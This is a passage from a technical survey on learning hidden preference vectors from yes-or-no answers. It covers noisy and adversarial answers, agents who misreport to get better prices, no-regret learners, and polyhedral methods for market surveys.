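### Many weights and random errors

Nowak extends probability updates to any finite list of N candidates, such as vectors θ on a grid. The learner asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by 1−β if the candidate agrees with the answer and by β if it doesn't, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β must lie between the true error rate and 1/2, so the learner treats the answers as less reliable than they are.

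This works well only if informative questions exist, which Nowak ensures with two conditions.

- It must be possible to get from any question to any other through a chain of questions in which each step changes the answer of only one candidate.
- Some mixture of questions must get both answers reasonably often from every candidate.

Both conditions hold when the learner can choose any direction and threshold. If no two candidates have the same value in the chosen direction, raising the threshold changes their answers one at a time from yes to no. If the learner uses a threshold below all their values and one above them all equally often, each candidate's answer is yes exactly half the time.

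An even split may still be impossible, for example when one candidate holds 60 percent of the probability. The learner then chooses with equal probability between the threshold just below that candidate's value and the one just above it. Only the leading candidate implies different answers to these two questions. If it is wrong, its answer therefore differs from the true candidate's on one of them, and the learner has a 50 percent chance of asking that one.

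Nowak proves that the probability of picking the wrong candidate after n answers is at most N·e^(−λn). With an error rate of 0.1 and β = 0.25, λ is 0.1. For a list of 1,000 customer profiles, 116 questions bring that probability below 1 percent, however many weights each profile has. The guarantee is much weaker if the second condition nearly fails. If each of 100 candidates accepts only its own favourite option, as in the earlier lottery example, λ falls to 0.004 and the required number of questions rises 25-fold.

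The method is impractical for a fine grid. With ten weights and 100 possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ candidates, and no computer could store all their probabilities. The method also needs 507 questions to guarantee a failure rate of 1 percent. Asking about one weight at a time and repeating each question until one answer leads by four takes about 350 questions for the same failure rate.

The true θ will also rarely be exactly on the list. Nowak's safeguard divides the questions into three equal parts. The learner uses one part for the search and another for randomly chosen questions, from which it picks the candidate with the fewest errors. If the two parts produce different candidates, it uses the last part for questions where they disagree and keeps the one with fewer errors. With 300 questions, the expected error rate of the chosen candidate is at most ten percentage points above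 that of the better of the two.

### A limited number of lies

A learner can exploit the pattern in random errors, but deliberate lies may not follow one. In the 1970s, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between 1 and n if some of the answers may be lies. With 1,000 numbers and at most one lie, the learner can finish in at most 21 questions by asking each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ. At least 14 questions are necessary, because each number fits q+1 sequences of q answers (one without a lie and q with one lie), and 1,000·(q+1) can't exceed the 2^q possible sequences. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Rivest and co-authors found the optimal order of the number of questions when the learner knows there are at most C lies, which is log n + C log log n + C log C.

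Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a harder version of the game, in which the learner searches for a vector. The adversary chooses the direction of every question and can falsify C answers, but the learner doesn't know C. The learner can no longer repeat a question, because the same direction may never come up again.

### Combining several answers into one safe cut

Suppose first that the learner knows that at most c answers are false. The true θ then contradicts at most c answers, so the learner may discard only vectors that contradict more than c. A single answer is never enough to rule out a vector, because it could be false.

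With one weight, the learner can wait until c+1 answers at the same threshold agree, since at least one of them must be true. With two weights, one of the lines from the questions will eventually be a safe cut. With three or more weights, it is possible that none of the questions provides a safe cut, no matter how many answers the learner collects.

To see why, suppose all the questions define planes through the centroid of K, and the vectors that fit every answer form an upside-down, many-sided pyramid with its tip at the centroid and one face for each answer. A vector just outside a face contradicts only the answer that produced that face, so if that answer is false, cutting along the face could discard θ. This is true of every face, however many there are. But a horizontal plane through the tip is a safe cut, because every vector below it contradicts about half of the answers or more,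 even though nobody asked a question in that direction.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how to find such a plane in general.

1. **Collect answers without cutting.** The learner keeps K fixed and sets every threshold at the centroid. (Like Projected Volume, it uses the centroid of an expanded set.) If K is already narrow in the direction of a question, the learner prices from K and doesn't record the answer.
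2. **Mark the protected vectors.** These are all the vectors that contradict at most c of the recorded answers. They include θ, but they need not form a convex set.
3. **Find a point outside their convex hull.** By a theorem of Carathéodory, every point of the hull is an average of at most d+1 protected vectors. If the average contradicts an answer, at least one of those vectors does too. No point of the hull can therefore contradict more than c(d+1) answers.
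4. **Use test points near the centroid.** The learner places two test points on each of the d axes, one on either side of the centroid. Every recorded plane passes through the centroid, so every answer rules out at least one test point. After 2d·c(d+1) + 1 answers, some test point must contradict more than c(d+1) of them and so lie outside the hull.
5. **Cut between that point and the hull.** A plane that separates the two keeps every protected vector. Because it passes close to the centroid, it also removes a fixed share of the volume.

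In the last step, the learner uses the perceptron algorithm to find a plane. It starts with a trial plane and adjusts it whenever it finds a protected vector on the wrong side. Searching for these vectors means considering every way of ignoring c answers, so the computation grows exponentially with c.

If one answer may be false, the learner needs 13 answers per safe cut with two weights and 221 with ten. Any threshold in those rounds may be a mistake.

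### When the number of false answers is unknown

A learner that doesn't know C could allow for a very large number of lies, but it would then hardly ever cut the candidate set. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead run about log₂ T copies of the procedure over T rounds. In each round, the learner picks copy j with probability 2^−j, and only that copy records the answer.

Suppose there are T = 65,536 rounds and 100 false answers. Copy 1 handles half the rounds and receives about 50 false answers. Copy 7 handles one round in 128 and receives fewer than one on average. The adversary can't target a particular copy because it doesn't know which one the learner will pick. Every copy tolerates on the order of log T false answers, which is enough for copy 7 and all slower copies, whatever the adversary does.

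The fast copies may discard θ, so whenever a copy makes a cut, all faster copies make the same cut. If a fast copy has narrowed its candidates to wrong vectors, these cuts remove them. When the chosen copy's candidate set is already narrow in a direction, the learner sets its price using the slowest copy whose set is also narrow in that direction.

For a fixed probability of failure, the number of mistakes larger than ε is at most of order d³·log(d/ε)·log T·(log T + C). The bound grows in proportion to C because the copies that tolerate C false answers handle only about one round in C. In the example with ten weights and a failure rate of 1 percent, copy 7 would need more than 6,800 answers for its first cut but would receive only about 512, so the guarantee is informative only for much longer runs.

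### Lowering probabilities instead of cutting

Paes Leme and colleagues' method for exact answers also tolerates false ones. It raises or lowers the probability of the vectors on either side of a strip and never discards any, so it doesn't need to search for safe cuts.

A mistake with a true answer multiplies the probability close to θ by 1.5, and a false answer can at worst halve it. Two such mistakes multiply it by 2.25, which more than offsets one false answer. By the same argument as for exact answers, the learner makes at most (d·ln(4/ε) + C·ln 2)/ln 1.5 mistakes in rounds with true answers, plus at most C in rounds with false ones. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, each false answer adds about 2.7 mistakes to the earlier limit of 147, so the limit with 100 false answers is 418. The learner doesn't need to know C, which appears only in the proof.

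This bound, C + d log(1/ε), has the best possible order. The C term is necessary because an adversary can lie in all of the first C rounds, when the learner knows nothing, and the d log(1/ε) term is necessary even without lies. With one weight, the bound is consistent with the result of Rivest and co-authors, in which C is multiplied by log log n, because their result counts all questions, while this bound counts only those with a large error.

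This method is practical only for a few weights, so Paes Leme and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for the absolute error. It sets the threshold at u·z, where z is the mean of the current distribution, and multiplies the probability density at each vector v by 1 + u·(v−z)/3 after a yes and 1 − u·(v−z)/3 after a no. The average of v−z is zero, so the total probability stays at 1. The density also stays log-concave (its logarithm is a concave function), so its mean is easy to approximate.

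These updates are small. If the possible limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a refusal at 0.5 lowers the next price only to 0.472. The change is smallest close to the threshold, so small distortions hardly affect this learner. Suppose the adversary shifts the agent's value before each comparison. A shift can reverse the answer only if it is larger than the distance between the value and the threshold, so a small shift can reverse only answers that have little effect on the probability near θ. The total error is of order C₁ + d log T, where C₁ is the total size of the shifts. If the adversary shifts every value by 1/T, all T rounds count as corrupted, but C₁ is only 1.

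### A bound that does not grow with the number of rounds

Neither of these bounds suits random errors. If a tenth of 65,536 answers are wrong, C is about 6,554, and a bound of order C is not very informative. For random flips, Liu and colleagues had shown that the expected total error can stay finite however many rounds there are, but their bound was of order d²⁵ for a fixed error rate. They asked whether a polynomial-time method could achieve a bound with a reasonable power of d.

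*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, November 2026) answered this question with a bound of order √d/κ², which is the best possible order. Here κ = 1−2p, where p is the error rate. The factor 1/κ² is about 1.6 when p = 0.1 and 25 when p = 0.4.

The method extends Gupta and colleagues' method for learning from an agent's observed choices. Because κ is unknown, the learner runs several copies with different settings and averages their estimates.

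To see how the bound arises, let a be the total error in rounds with right answers and b the total error in rounds with wrong answers. Sakaue proves that, up to a constant factor,

a − b ≤ √d + √(√d·b).

This is a small-loss bound, so its right-hand side depends on the amount of error, not the number of rounds. Let E = a + b be the total error. If each answer is wrong with probability p, then a − b is κE on average, and b is at most E. So κE is at most of order √d + √(√d·E), which implies that E is at most of order √d/κ². This argument requires the error rate to stay below a fixed number less than 1/2 at every distance from the threshold, so it doesn't cover buyers whose answers become coin tosses near their limit.

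The inequality for a − b holds for any pattern of errors, including one chosen by an adversary. The total error is (a − b) + 2b, and each false answer adds at most 2 to b, so the total is of order √d + C regardless of T. When the agent's value shifts, b is at most C₁, so √d replaces the d log T term in the bound of Paes Leme and colleagues.

| Method | What the bound limits | Order of the bound | Computation |
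|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, safe cuts | mistakes larger than ε | d³ log(d/ε) log T (log T + C) | slightly more than polynomial in T |
| Paes Leme and colleagues, with a strip | mistakes larger than ε | C + d log(1/ε) | up to T^d |
| Paes Leme and colleagues, log-concave | total error | C₁ + d log T | polynomial |
| Sakaue, random flips | total error | √d/κ² | polynomial |
| Sakaue's inequality, C false answers | total error | √d + C | polynomial |

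The method with a strip still has the best bound on the number of mistakes at fine precision. Of the methods in the table, only the one based on safe cuts has a bound on a seller's pricing loss, of order d³ log(dT) log T (log T + C).

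## Agents that learn or misreport during the search

An agent's answers determine what the learner offers next, so an agent that understands the search may lie to get better offers. An agent that is still learning can mislead the learner unintentionally because it reacts slowly when an offer changes. The methods for both cases control what the agent earns from its answers and when those answers take effect.

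### Lying to get better offers

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* gives an example with seven sums of money in which a participant can gain by lying under the usual practice of carrying out one of her choices, picked at random. Suppose the sums are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70 euros, and she chooses between each sum offered and a lottery with a 3-in-8 chance of 80 euros. She cares only about the average payoff, so the lottery is worth 30 euros to her. When she is indifferent, she takes the money.

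| | Truthful answers | Answers as if the lottery were worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First question | offered 40, takes the money | offered 40, takes the lottery |
| Second question | offered 20, takes the lottery | offered 60, takes the money |
| Third question | offered 30, takes the money | offered 50, takes the money |
| Average payoff | 33.3 euros | 46.7 euros |

Turning down 40 euros costs her 10 euros if the experimenter picks the first question. But it moves the search to the upper half of the list, where the other two questions are worth 30 and 20 euros more to her. The experimenter then concludes that the lottery is worth between 40 and 50 euros to her.

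Always carrying out the last choice would make matters worse. She would refuse 40 and 60, and then accept 70.

### Making the exaggeration predictable

The paper's remedy allows some exaggeration but makes it predictable. When the search ends at a sum, the participant receives that sum with a probability that falls steeply as the sum rises. Otherwise, she plays the lottery.

Suppose this probability falls to a third of its value with every 10-euro step, and let q be the probability for 40 euros. Compared with the lottery, she gains 10q on average if the search ends at 40, 20·q/3 (about 6.7q) if it ends at 50, 3.3q if it ends at 60, and nothing if it ends at 30, the truthful answer. She therefore answers as if the lottery were worth 40, one step too high, and the experimenter subtracts that step.

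The paper proves that if the probabilities fall fast enough, everyone whose true value is on the list exaggerates by exactly one step. If the true value lies between two listed sums, the report still determines it to within an interval two steps wide. The number of questions is O(log(1/ε)), as with truthful answers. For a range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the experimenter needs steps of 0.005 and eight questions.

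The scheme makes the stakes so small that a real participant might not answer carefully. To keep a participant like this one from exaggerating by two steps, the probability must fall by more than half at each step. With 200 steps, almost nobody would receive one of the higher sums. The theorem's condition is even stricter. In the seven-sum example, it requires each probability to be less than a sixteenth of the one before, so a search that ends at 70 euros pays out that sum less than once in 16 million times.

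The probability can fall more gently if the experimenter corrects for a larger exaggeration. Suppose the sums run from 0 to 1, the search can end at any sum x, and the participant then receives x with probability 1−x. If the lottery is worth v to her, her average gain is (1−x)(x−v), which is largest at x = (1+v)/2. Someone with v = 0.3 reports 0.65, and the experimenter recovers 2·0.65 − 1 = 0.3. But this correction doubles any error in the report, and it's accurate only if the experimenter models her attitude to risk correctly.

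### Questions about beliefs

The same problem arises when θ is a list of n probabilities, one for each event the agent thinks possible. A bet that pays u₁ if the first event happens, u₂ if the second happens, and so on is worth u·θ to her. The learner could find each probability by binary search, comparing a bet on that event with a sure payment. This takes O(n log(n/ε)) questions in total.

If the learner carries out the last choice, however, the agent can claim that the last event is almost certain. The final question then offers her a large sure payment, and she takes it. Every agent has this incentive, whatever she believes, so the learner can't work out her real beliefs by correcting for exaggeration. Asking about the events in random order doesn't help, because she can wait to see which one comes last.

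*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* solves this by restricting which bets the learner offers. Each possible belief b has one bet, which pays b_i/|b| if event i happens, where |b| is the length of the vector b. This payoff rule is called the spherical scoring rule. The bet's expected value to an agent with belief θ is θ·b/|b|, which is largest when b equals θ.

Suppose she thinks that it will rain with probability 0.8.

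| Bet designed for a rain probability of | Pays if it rains | Pays if it stays dry | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.919 | 0.394 | 0.814 |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.110 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |

She prefers the bet for 0.9 to the bet for 0.7, as does anyone who puts the probability of rain above 0.791. The choice is therefore an ordinary yes-or-no question with that threshold.

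In each round, the learner picks two beliefs from the candidate set, offers the agent the bet that suits each one, and discards the beliefs that contradict her choice. At the end, it pays out the bet she chose in the last question. Both of the final bets suit beliefs very close to her own if she has been truthful, but if she has lied, they suit some other belief and are worth less to her.

She may still gain slightly from a lie, because the final bets don't match her belief exactly. The loss from a mismatch grows only with its square, though, so this gain is very small. For two events and a precision of 0.01, it is at most 0.00005. To keep the gain below τ with high probability, the learner needs

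O(n^1.5 · log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)))

questions, about √n·log n times as many as the manipulable search. A constant factor more questions ensures that even an agent who exploits the remaining gain ends up within ε of her true belief. The learner must also be able to observe which event happens, since the bets depend on it.

Exact truthfulness is possible for some kinds of preferences. The learner keeps track of the agent's favourite option so far, compares it with one new option at a time and gives her the favourite at the end. Lying can't get her a better option and may lose her one she prefers. But the learner has to work through a fine grid covering all possible preferences, so the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of weights.

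### Agents who give up a little now

A returning customer can mislead a seller without any special payment scheme. If the seller bisects, the buyer with a limit of 0.63 gains 0.13 by buying at 0.5, but the next price is then 0.75, which is above her limit. If she refuses to buy at 0.5, she gives up the 0.13 but can buy at 0.25 in the next round and gain 0.38.

Whether this is worth it depends on her patience. Let β be her discount factor, so that she values a gain t rounds from now at β^t times the same gain today. Haghtalab and colleagues make lying unattractive by having the learner ignore each answer for D rounds. A lie today can then only affect her payoffs from round D onwards. If no payoff exceeds 1, those payoffs are worth at most

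β^D + β^(D+1) + ... = β^D/(1−β)

to her, and she won't give up more than that today. Her answers therefore fit the error-margin model with γ = β^D/(1−β), and the learner can make γ as small as it likes by waiting longer.

| Discount factor | Delay needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 rounds |
| 0.99 | 917 rounds |
| 0.999 | 11,508 rounds |

No delay deters an agent who values the distant future as much as the present.

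The seller can still earn money while waiting. In Haghtalab and colleagues' method for a single buyer, the seller tests the midpoint of the interval and then charges a low, safe price until the delay is over. The seller makes the delay long enough to keep the margin at a quarter of the interval's width, and moves the boundary back by that margin. The table follows the buyer with a limit of 0.63 and a discount factor of 0.9, assuming she lies whenever the margin allows it.

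| Test price | Margin | Answer | Remaining interval | Rounds at the safe price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | falsely refuses | 0 to 0.75 | 37 |
| 0.375 | 0.188 | accepts | 0.188 to 0.75 | 40 |
| 0.469 | 0.141 | accepts | 0.328 to 0.75 | 43 |
| 0.539 | 0.105 | falsely refuses | 0.328 to 0.645 | 46 |

The interval shrinks to three quarters of its width each time and still contains 0.63 after two lies. Because the margin shrinks with the interval, the precision has no fixed limit. The buyer has no reason to refuse the safe price, since the seller ignores her answers in those rounds.

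With H = 1/(1−β), the seller's regret over T rounds is O(log T + H log H). The first term comes from the test prices, each of which can lose up to 1. The second comes from the rounds at the safe price, where the loss is roughly proportional to the width of the interval, so most of it occurs in the early waiting periods. The best known lower bound is of order log log T + H. An earlier method by Drutsa has regret O(H log H log log T), which is lower when the buyer is impatient and T is very large.

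All this assumes that the seller knows β. If the seller doesn't, Haghtalab and colleagues run several searches side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine their intervals. The regret then includes H multiplied by log T, so patient buyers cost the seller more.

### A patient attacker with several targets

Delays also work when the hidden preference has many parts. In Haghtalab and colleagues' game, a defender wants to divide protection among n targets to minimize the attacker's highest payoff, without wasting protection on targets that nobody would attack.

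Every attack gives a lower bound on the protection that the attacked target needs. That target currently offers the attacker the highest payoff. If the best division left the target less protected than it is now, the attacker's payoff there would be even higher, and the division wouldn't be the best.

For example, suppose attacking an airport is worth 1 minus its protection, attacking a port is worth 0.6 minus its protection, and the defender has one unit of protection in total. The possible divisions form a triangle like the one for coffee and tea, so the defender starts at its centroid and gives each target 1/3. The airport is now worth 0.67 to the attacker and the port 0.27. The attacker chooses the airport, so the airport needs at least 1/3. The centroid of the remaining triangle gives the airport 5/9 and the port 2/9. The attacker chooses the airport again, so it needs at least 5/9.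 The best division is 0.7 for the airport and 0.3 for the port.

A patient attacker may choose a slightly worse target to mislead the defender, so the Clinch method lowers each bound by a small margin. Once the possible range for one target is very small, Clinch fixes that target's protection and continues with the others, much as Projected Volume sets aside thin directions. If the payoffs respond steadily to protection, Clinch finds the best division of protection to within ε in O(n log(n/ε)) attacks. The best earlier methods needed on the order of n³ attacks. Any method needs at least about n·log(1/ε)/log n, because each attack picks one of n targets and so conveys at most log₂ n bits.

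### When past payments shape present choices

The agents discussed so far know their preferences and choose their answers deliberately. Many programs that play games or place bids instead learn from experience which action works best. A common assumption is that these programs have no regret in the long run. An agent's regret is how much more total reward it would have received by always taking the best single action. Typical learning algorithms keep regret below C√T over T rounds for some constant C, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero, but the agent can still choose badly for a while.

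Zhang and colleagues show why this makes a binary search on payments fail. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 to the agent and action B is worth 0.4. The learner pays 0.5 for B for 100 rounds. B is then better by 0.2 per round and builds a total lead of 20. When the learner lowers the payment to 0.2, A becomes better by 0.1 per round, but an agent that favours the action with the higher total so far will keep choosing B for another 200 rounds. A learner who watches only the first 100 of these would conclude that the gap is below 0.2, and the search would discard the true gap of 0.3.

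An agent can have negative regret, meaning its choices so far have earned more than any single action taken every time would have. It can then choose badly for some time without breaking its regret guarantee, so its choices during that time reveal nothing about its preferences.

### Payments as a zero-sum game

Zhang and colleagues replace the search with a game in which the learner tries to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent has m actions with hidden utilities, shifted so that they average zero. In each round, the learner chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for every action, and the payments must add up to m. The agent's payoff is the utility of the action it takes plus the payment for that action.

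The learner does best by paying 1 minus each action's utility, which makes every action worth exactly 1. With any other payments, some action is worth more than 1, because the total is fixed. The equilibrium payments are therefore the negatives of the utilities plus a constant. In the example, the shifted utilities are 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, so the payments are 0.85 and 1.15, which differ by the utility gap of 0.3.

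The learner can reach these payments without knowing the utilities. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others so that the total stays at m. With two actions and a step of 0.02, if the agent chooses A, the payments change from 1 and 1 to 0.99 and 1.01. At the end, the learner estimates each action's utility as the negative of its average payment.

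The proof considers the whole run, so it doesn't matter how quickly the agent reacts.

1. The learner's updates are themselves a no-regret method. Had it paid the equilibrium payments throughout, the agent would have earned exactly T. So the agent earns at most T + R, where R is a limit on the learner's regret and is of order √(mT).
2. The agent's regret is at most C√T, so no single action would have earned it more than T + R + C√T. No action's utility plus average payment can therefore exceed 1 by more than e = (R + C√T)/T.
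3. These sums average exactly 1 over all actions. If none is more than e above 1, none can be more than (m−1)e below it.

The estimates are thus within (m−1)e of the utilities, and reaching precision ε takes O((m³ + C²m²)/ε²) rounds. The payments cost about 1 per round. The learner can set a separate payment for each action, so it avoids the hidden comparisons that lead to the T^(1/4) lower bound Feng and colleagues proved for a single shared rate.

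Some dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable. An agent with a gap of 0.3 could behave as if its gap were 0.3 + 2ε. This adds at most 2ε of regret per round, so the agent stays within its regret limit for C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 rounds when C = 1 and ε = 0.01. Until then, the learner can't tell the two gaps apart.

### The two-payment test

A binary search can still work if the agent starts learning afresh with each new payment. The learner can arrange this with contexts, signals that tell the agent which situation it is in, provided the agent learns separately in each context. Yorulmaz and Başar use contexts to find each action's gap to the best action. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the interval has width w, one step goes as follows.

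1. The learner picks two payments for the action, one a quarter of w below the midpoint and one a quarter of w above it.
2. It offers each payment for 256C²/w² rounds, rounded up, in a new context.
3. It labels the payment "best" if the agent chose the paid action in at least three quarters of the rounds, "not best" if it did so in at most one quarter, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
4. It cuts the interval at each conclusive payment, with the boundary moved back by w/12.

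On the first interval with C = 1, the payments are 0.25 and 0.75, and each lasts 256 rounds. The agent's regret in each context is at most √256 = 16. Suppose it chooses the paid action in at least 192 rounds at a payment of 0.25. If the gap is larger than 0.25, each of those rounds adds the excess to its regret. The excess is therefore at most 16/192 = 1/12, so the gap is at most 0.25 + 1/12 = 1/3. The other bounds follow in the same way.

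| Payment | Chosen in 192 rounds or more | Chosen in 64 rounds or fewer | Anything in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | gap at most 1/3 | gap at least 1/6 | gap below 1/2 |
| 0.75 | gap at most 5/6 | gap at least 2/3 | gap above 1/2 |

A single payment at the midpoint, 0.5, would fail if the gap were also 0.5, because the agent would be indifferent and could choose either action in any pattern. With two payments half a unit apart, the gap is always at least 0.25 away from one of them. At that payment, the agent loses at least 0.25 with every wrong choice, so it can make at most 64 wrong choices and the result is conclusive.

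For the agent with a gap of 0.3, each wrong choice at the payment of 0.75 adds 0.45 to its regret. It makes at most 35 such choices, so the label is "best" and the gap is at most 5/6. At the payment of 0.25, the agent could choose B in all 256 rounds and have a regret of only 12.8, so any label is possible. Depending on that label, the remaining interval is 0 to 1/3, 1/6 to 5/6 or 0 to 5/6, and all three contain 0.3.

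In the worst case, 5/6 of the width remains. Yorulmaz and Başar's update does not use inconclusive results, although these also limit the gap, as the last column of the table shows. Using them as well would leave at most 2/3 of the width.

### Why the rounds add up to 1/ε²

A narrower interval requires longer tests, because the payments are closer to the gap and the agent loses less from a wrong choice. Halving the interval's width halves this loss. Because the agent's regret limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the learner then needs four times as many rounds.

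If every step leaves 5/6 of the width, each step takes 1.44 times as many rounds as the one before, so all the steps together take at most about 3.3 times as many rounds as the last. The last step starts with a width above ε, so its two payments take at most about 512C²/ε² rounds, and the whole search takes at most about 1,700C²/ε² rounds per action. For C = 1 and a final width of 0.01, that is up to 17 million rounds. If the agent reacted at once to each payment, the search would need only seven rounds.

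Zhang and colleagues estimated that a binary search with signals would multiply the number of rounds by log(1/ε), because each step would need a full-length test. The two-payment test avoids this factor because the early tests are short. For m actions, it takes O(mC²/ε²) rounds, compared with O((m³ + C²m²)/ε²) for the zero-sum game.

The test also works with several agents whose payoffs depend on one another. While the learner studies one agent, it pays each of the others 2 for a prescribed action, which makes that action better than any other by at least 1. Each of them then takes a different action in at most C√N of N rounds. The learner must repeat this for every combination of the other agents' actions, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each.

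### If the agent does not keep its contexts apart

The result depends on the agent keeping a separate record for each context. Narrowing one gap to a width of 0.01 can take 26 steps, which require 52 contexts, and the agent must begin each context as if it had no experience. A program that runs a new copy of its learning algorithm for every signal meets this condition, but a person, or a program that generalises from one situation to the next, may not.

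Suppose the gap is 0.5 and the agent carries its totals over. During the 256 rounds at a payment of 0.25, A gains a lead of 64. When the payment rises to 0.75, B gains 0.25 on A per round, so it needs all 256 rounds to catch up. An agent that always picks the action with the higher total would choose A throughout. The learner would label the payment "not best", conclude that the gap is at least 2/3 and discard the true value. Yorulmaz and Başar describe relaxing this assumption as an open problem. The zero-sum game needs no contexts with a single agent, but Zhang and colleagues use them with several.

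The regret limit also excludes an agent that plans ahead. For example, an agent with a gap of 0.3 could act as if its gap were 0.8. In the first step, it would refuse the payment of 0.75 and give up about 115 over 256 rounds. The learner would then offer 0.75 and 0.92 for 2,304 rounds each, and the agent would gain about 1,400 by accepting the second payment. The two-payment test has no defence against this because it relies on the agent's regret staying below 16. In the zero-sum game, such an agent could gain little during the learning, because the learner's own regret limit holds whatever the agent does, so the agent can never earn more than T + R. But an agent that cares about how the learner will later use the estimate could still benefit from distorting it.

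## Questions that compare real options: surveys, robots and language models

Surveys, robots and tests of language models often ask for a choice between two options instead of naming a threshold. Each choice cuts the candidate set K, but the learner can only make cuts that correspond to an available pair of options.

### How a choice becomes a cut

Suppose the vectors a and b list the attributes of two options. An agent with the hidden preference vector θ chooses a if a·θ is at least b·θ, or equivalently if (a−b)·θ is at least 0. The choice is therefore a yes-or-no question with direction a−b and threshold 0.

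Even with the threshold fixed at 0, a comparison can show that a weight is above some nonzero number. Choices between options don't reveal the scale of θ, so the learner can require the weights to add up to 1. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be a hotel guest's weights for breakfast, parking and a pool. If she prefers a hotel with only breakfast to one with parking and a pool, θ₁ is at least θ₂ + θ₃, which equals 1 − θ₁, so θ₁ is at least 1/2.

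The shortage of options is a bigger obstacle. If every hotel either has or lacks each of the three features, and no feature puts guests off, only six cuts are possible. Three compare one feature with another, and three compare one feature with the other two together. The answers to all six questions sort guests into just 12 groups. A guest with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is in the same group as one with 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, so no question about these hotels can distinguish them. Ten features allow 28,501 cuts, and attributes with many levels, such as price, allow still more.

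### The polyhedral survey method

In 2004, Toubia, Hauser and Simester published a method for choosing which pairs of products to compare in a market survey. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe its steps in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*.

1. Find the analytic centre c of K (the point with the largest product of distances to the faces), which a computer can do quickly.
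2. Surround K with an ellipsoid centred on c and find its longest axis. If K has m faces with equations aᵢ·θ = bᵢ, the ellipsoid contains every θ for which the sum of (aᵢ·(θ−c))²/(bᵢ−aᵢ·c)² over all faces is at most m(m−1).
3. Follow the axis in both directions to the boundary of K. The two end points are preference vectors that fit all the answers so far but lie far apart.
4. For each end point, find the product that a customer with those weights would like best, among the products worth at most D to a customer with weights c. The learner draws the budget D at random, and draws again if both customers would pick the same product.
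5. Ask the respondent to choose between the two products, and cut K accordingly.

The budget is meant to make the two products about equally good for a customer at the centre, so that the cut passes close to c. Each product suits a different end of the axis, so the cut also separates the two ends.

For the hotel guest, K starts as a triangle with its analytic centre at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and one longest axis runs from (2/3, 0, 1/3) to (0, 2/3, 1/3). A budget of 0.5 allows only one feature. A customer with the weights at the first end would pick breakfast, and one with the weights at the second end would pick parking. The first question therefore compares breakfast with parking, which halves the triangle.

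Suppose the guest prefers breakfast. The remaining set is again a triangle, with its centroid at (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). The analytic centre differs, at (0.59, 0.16, 0.25), because the old limit θ₁ ≥ 0 still counts as a face although it now touches K only at a corner. The axis runs from (0.90, 0.10, 0) to (0.23, 0.23, 0.54). With D = 0.6, the two customers pick breakfast alone and parking with a pool, and this question halves K again. With D = 0.3, they pick parking and the pool, and one of the two answers removes only a third of K. The random budget D can therefore make a question much less useful.

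*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) reduces this luck. Its method tries several budgets and keeps the pair whose cut is closest to a right angle with the longest axis. In the hotel example, this rule selects a budget of 0.6 over 0.3.

### A guarantee for the survey method

According to Wei and colleagues, the original method works very well in practice, but nobody has proved that K shrinks to a single point. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, and the method does not control how far K extends from the analytic centre.

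Wei and colleagues propose a variant that chooses the cut first and then looks for a pair of products that produces it. In each round, the learner finds the smallest ball containing K and makes d−1 cuts through its centre, all at right angles to one another. The answers leave at most one corner piece of the ball, which fits into a smaller ball with a radius √(1 − 1/(d−1)) times as large. With three weights, two questions reduce the radius by at least 29 percent, but with ten weights, nine questions reduce it by only 6 percent. Reaching a precision of 0.01 with ten weights can therefore take up to 801 questions, about ten times as many as searching for one weight at a time.

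The guarantee also requires products whose attributes can be adjusted freely. In a worked example with three weights, the learner compares a product with attributes (1, 1, 0) with one that has (0.78, 0.60, 0.39). A hotel could adjust its price this finely, but it either has a pool or doesn't.

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated respondent who made no errors, starting from a candidate set about 40 times as long as it was wide. The original method made nearly parallel cuts for the first four questions. These left the range of one weight unchanged, but they shortened the set along its long direction faster than the new method did. After 12 questions, the two methods did not differ significantly. Parallel cuts were reasonable here because almost all the uncertainty was in one direction, as in the thin rectangle of the earlier sections. The new method has the advantage of a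 proof, but this test doesn't show that it saves questions.

### Correct answers that rule out the truth

Both 2025–26 methods also apply to a single curved utility function, such as the value of money to someone who dislikes risk. Straight pieces approximate the curve, and each weight is the rise in utility along one piece. With this approximation, a correct answer can remove the true weights from the set of candidates.

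Wei and colleagues give an example in which a sum x between 0 and 1 has utility 1 − (x−1)². The learner models utility as straight pieces that meet at 0.1 and 0.5. It offers a choice between 0.3 for certain and a lottery that pays 0.1 with probability 0.45 and 0.5 with probability 0.55. The respondent takes the sure sum because its true utility is 0.51, while the lottery's is 0.498. But the straight piece from 0.1 to 0.5 lies below the curve and gives the sure sum a utility of only 0.47. Under the learner's model, this choice makes sense only if utility decreases as the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that more money is never worse.

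*Modified Polyhedral Method* solves the problem by making every sum in a question a new joint between pieces, so the approximation is exact at the sums the respondent has compared. Each question can therefore add as many as three weights. Wei and colleagues instead use only sums that are already joints and add one new joint per round. If the curve's slope is at most L and the longest piece has length h, the approximation is off by at most Lh/4.

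### Why a robot may ask a useless question

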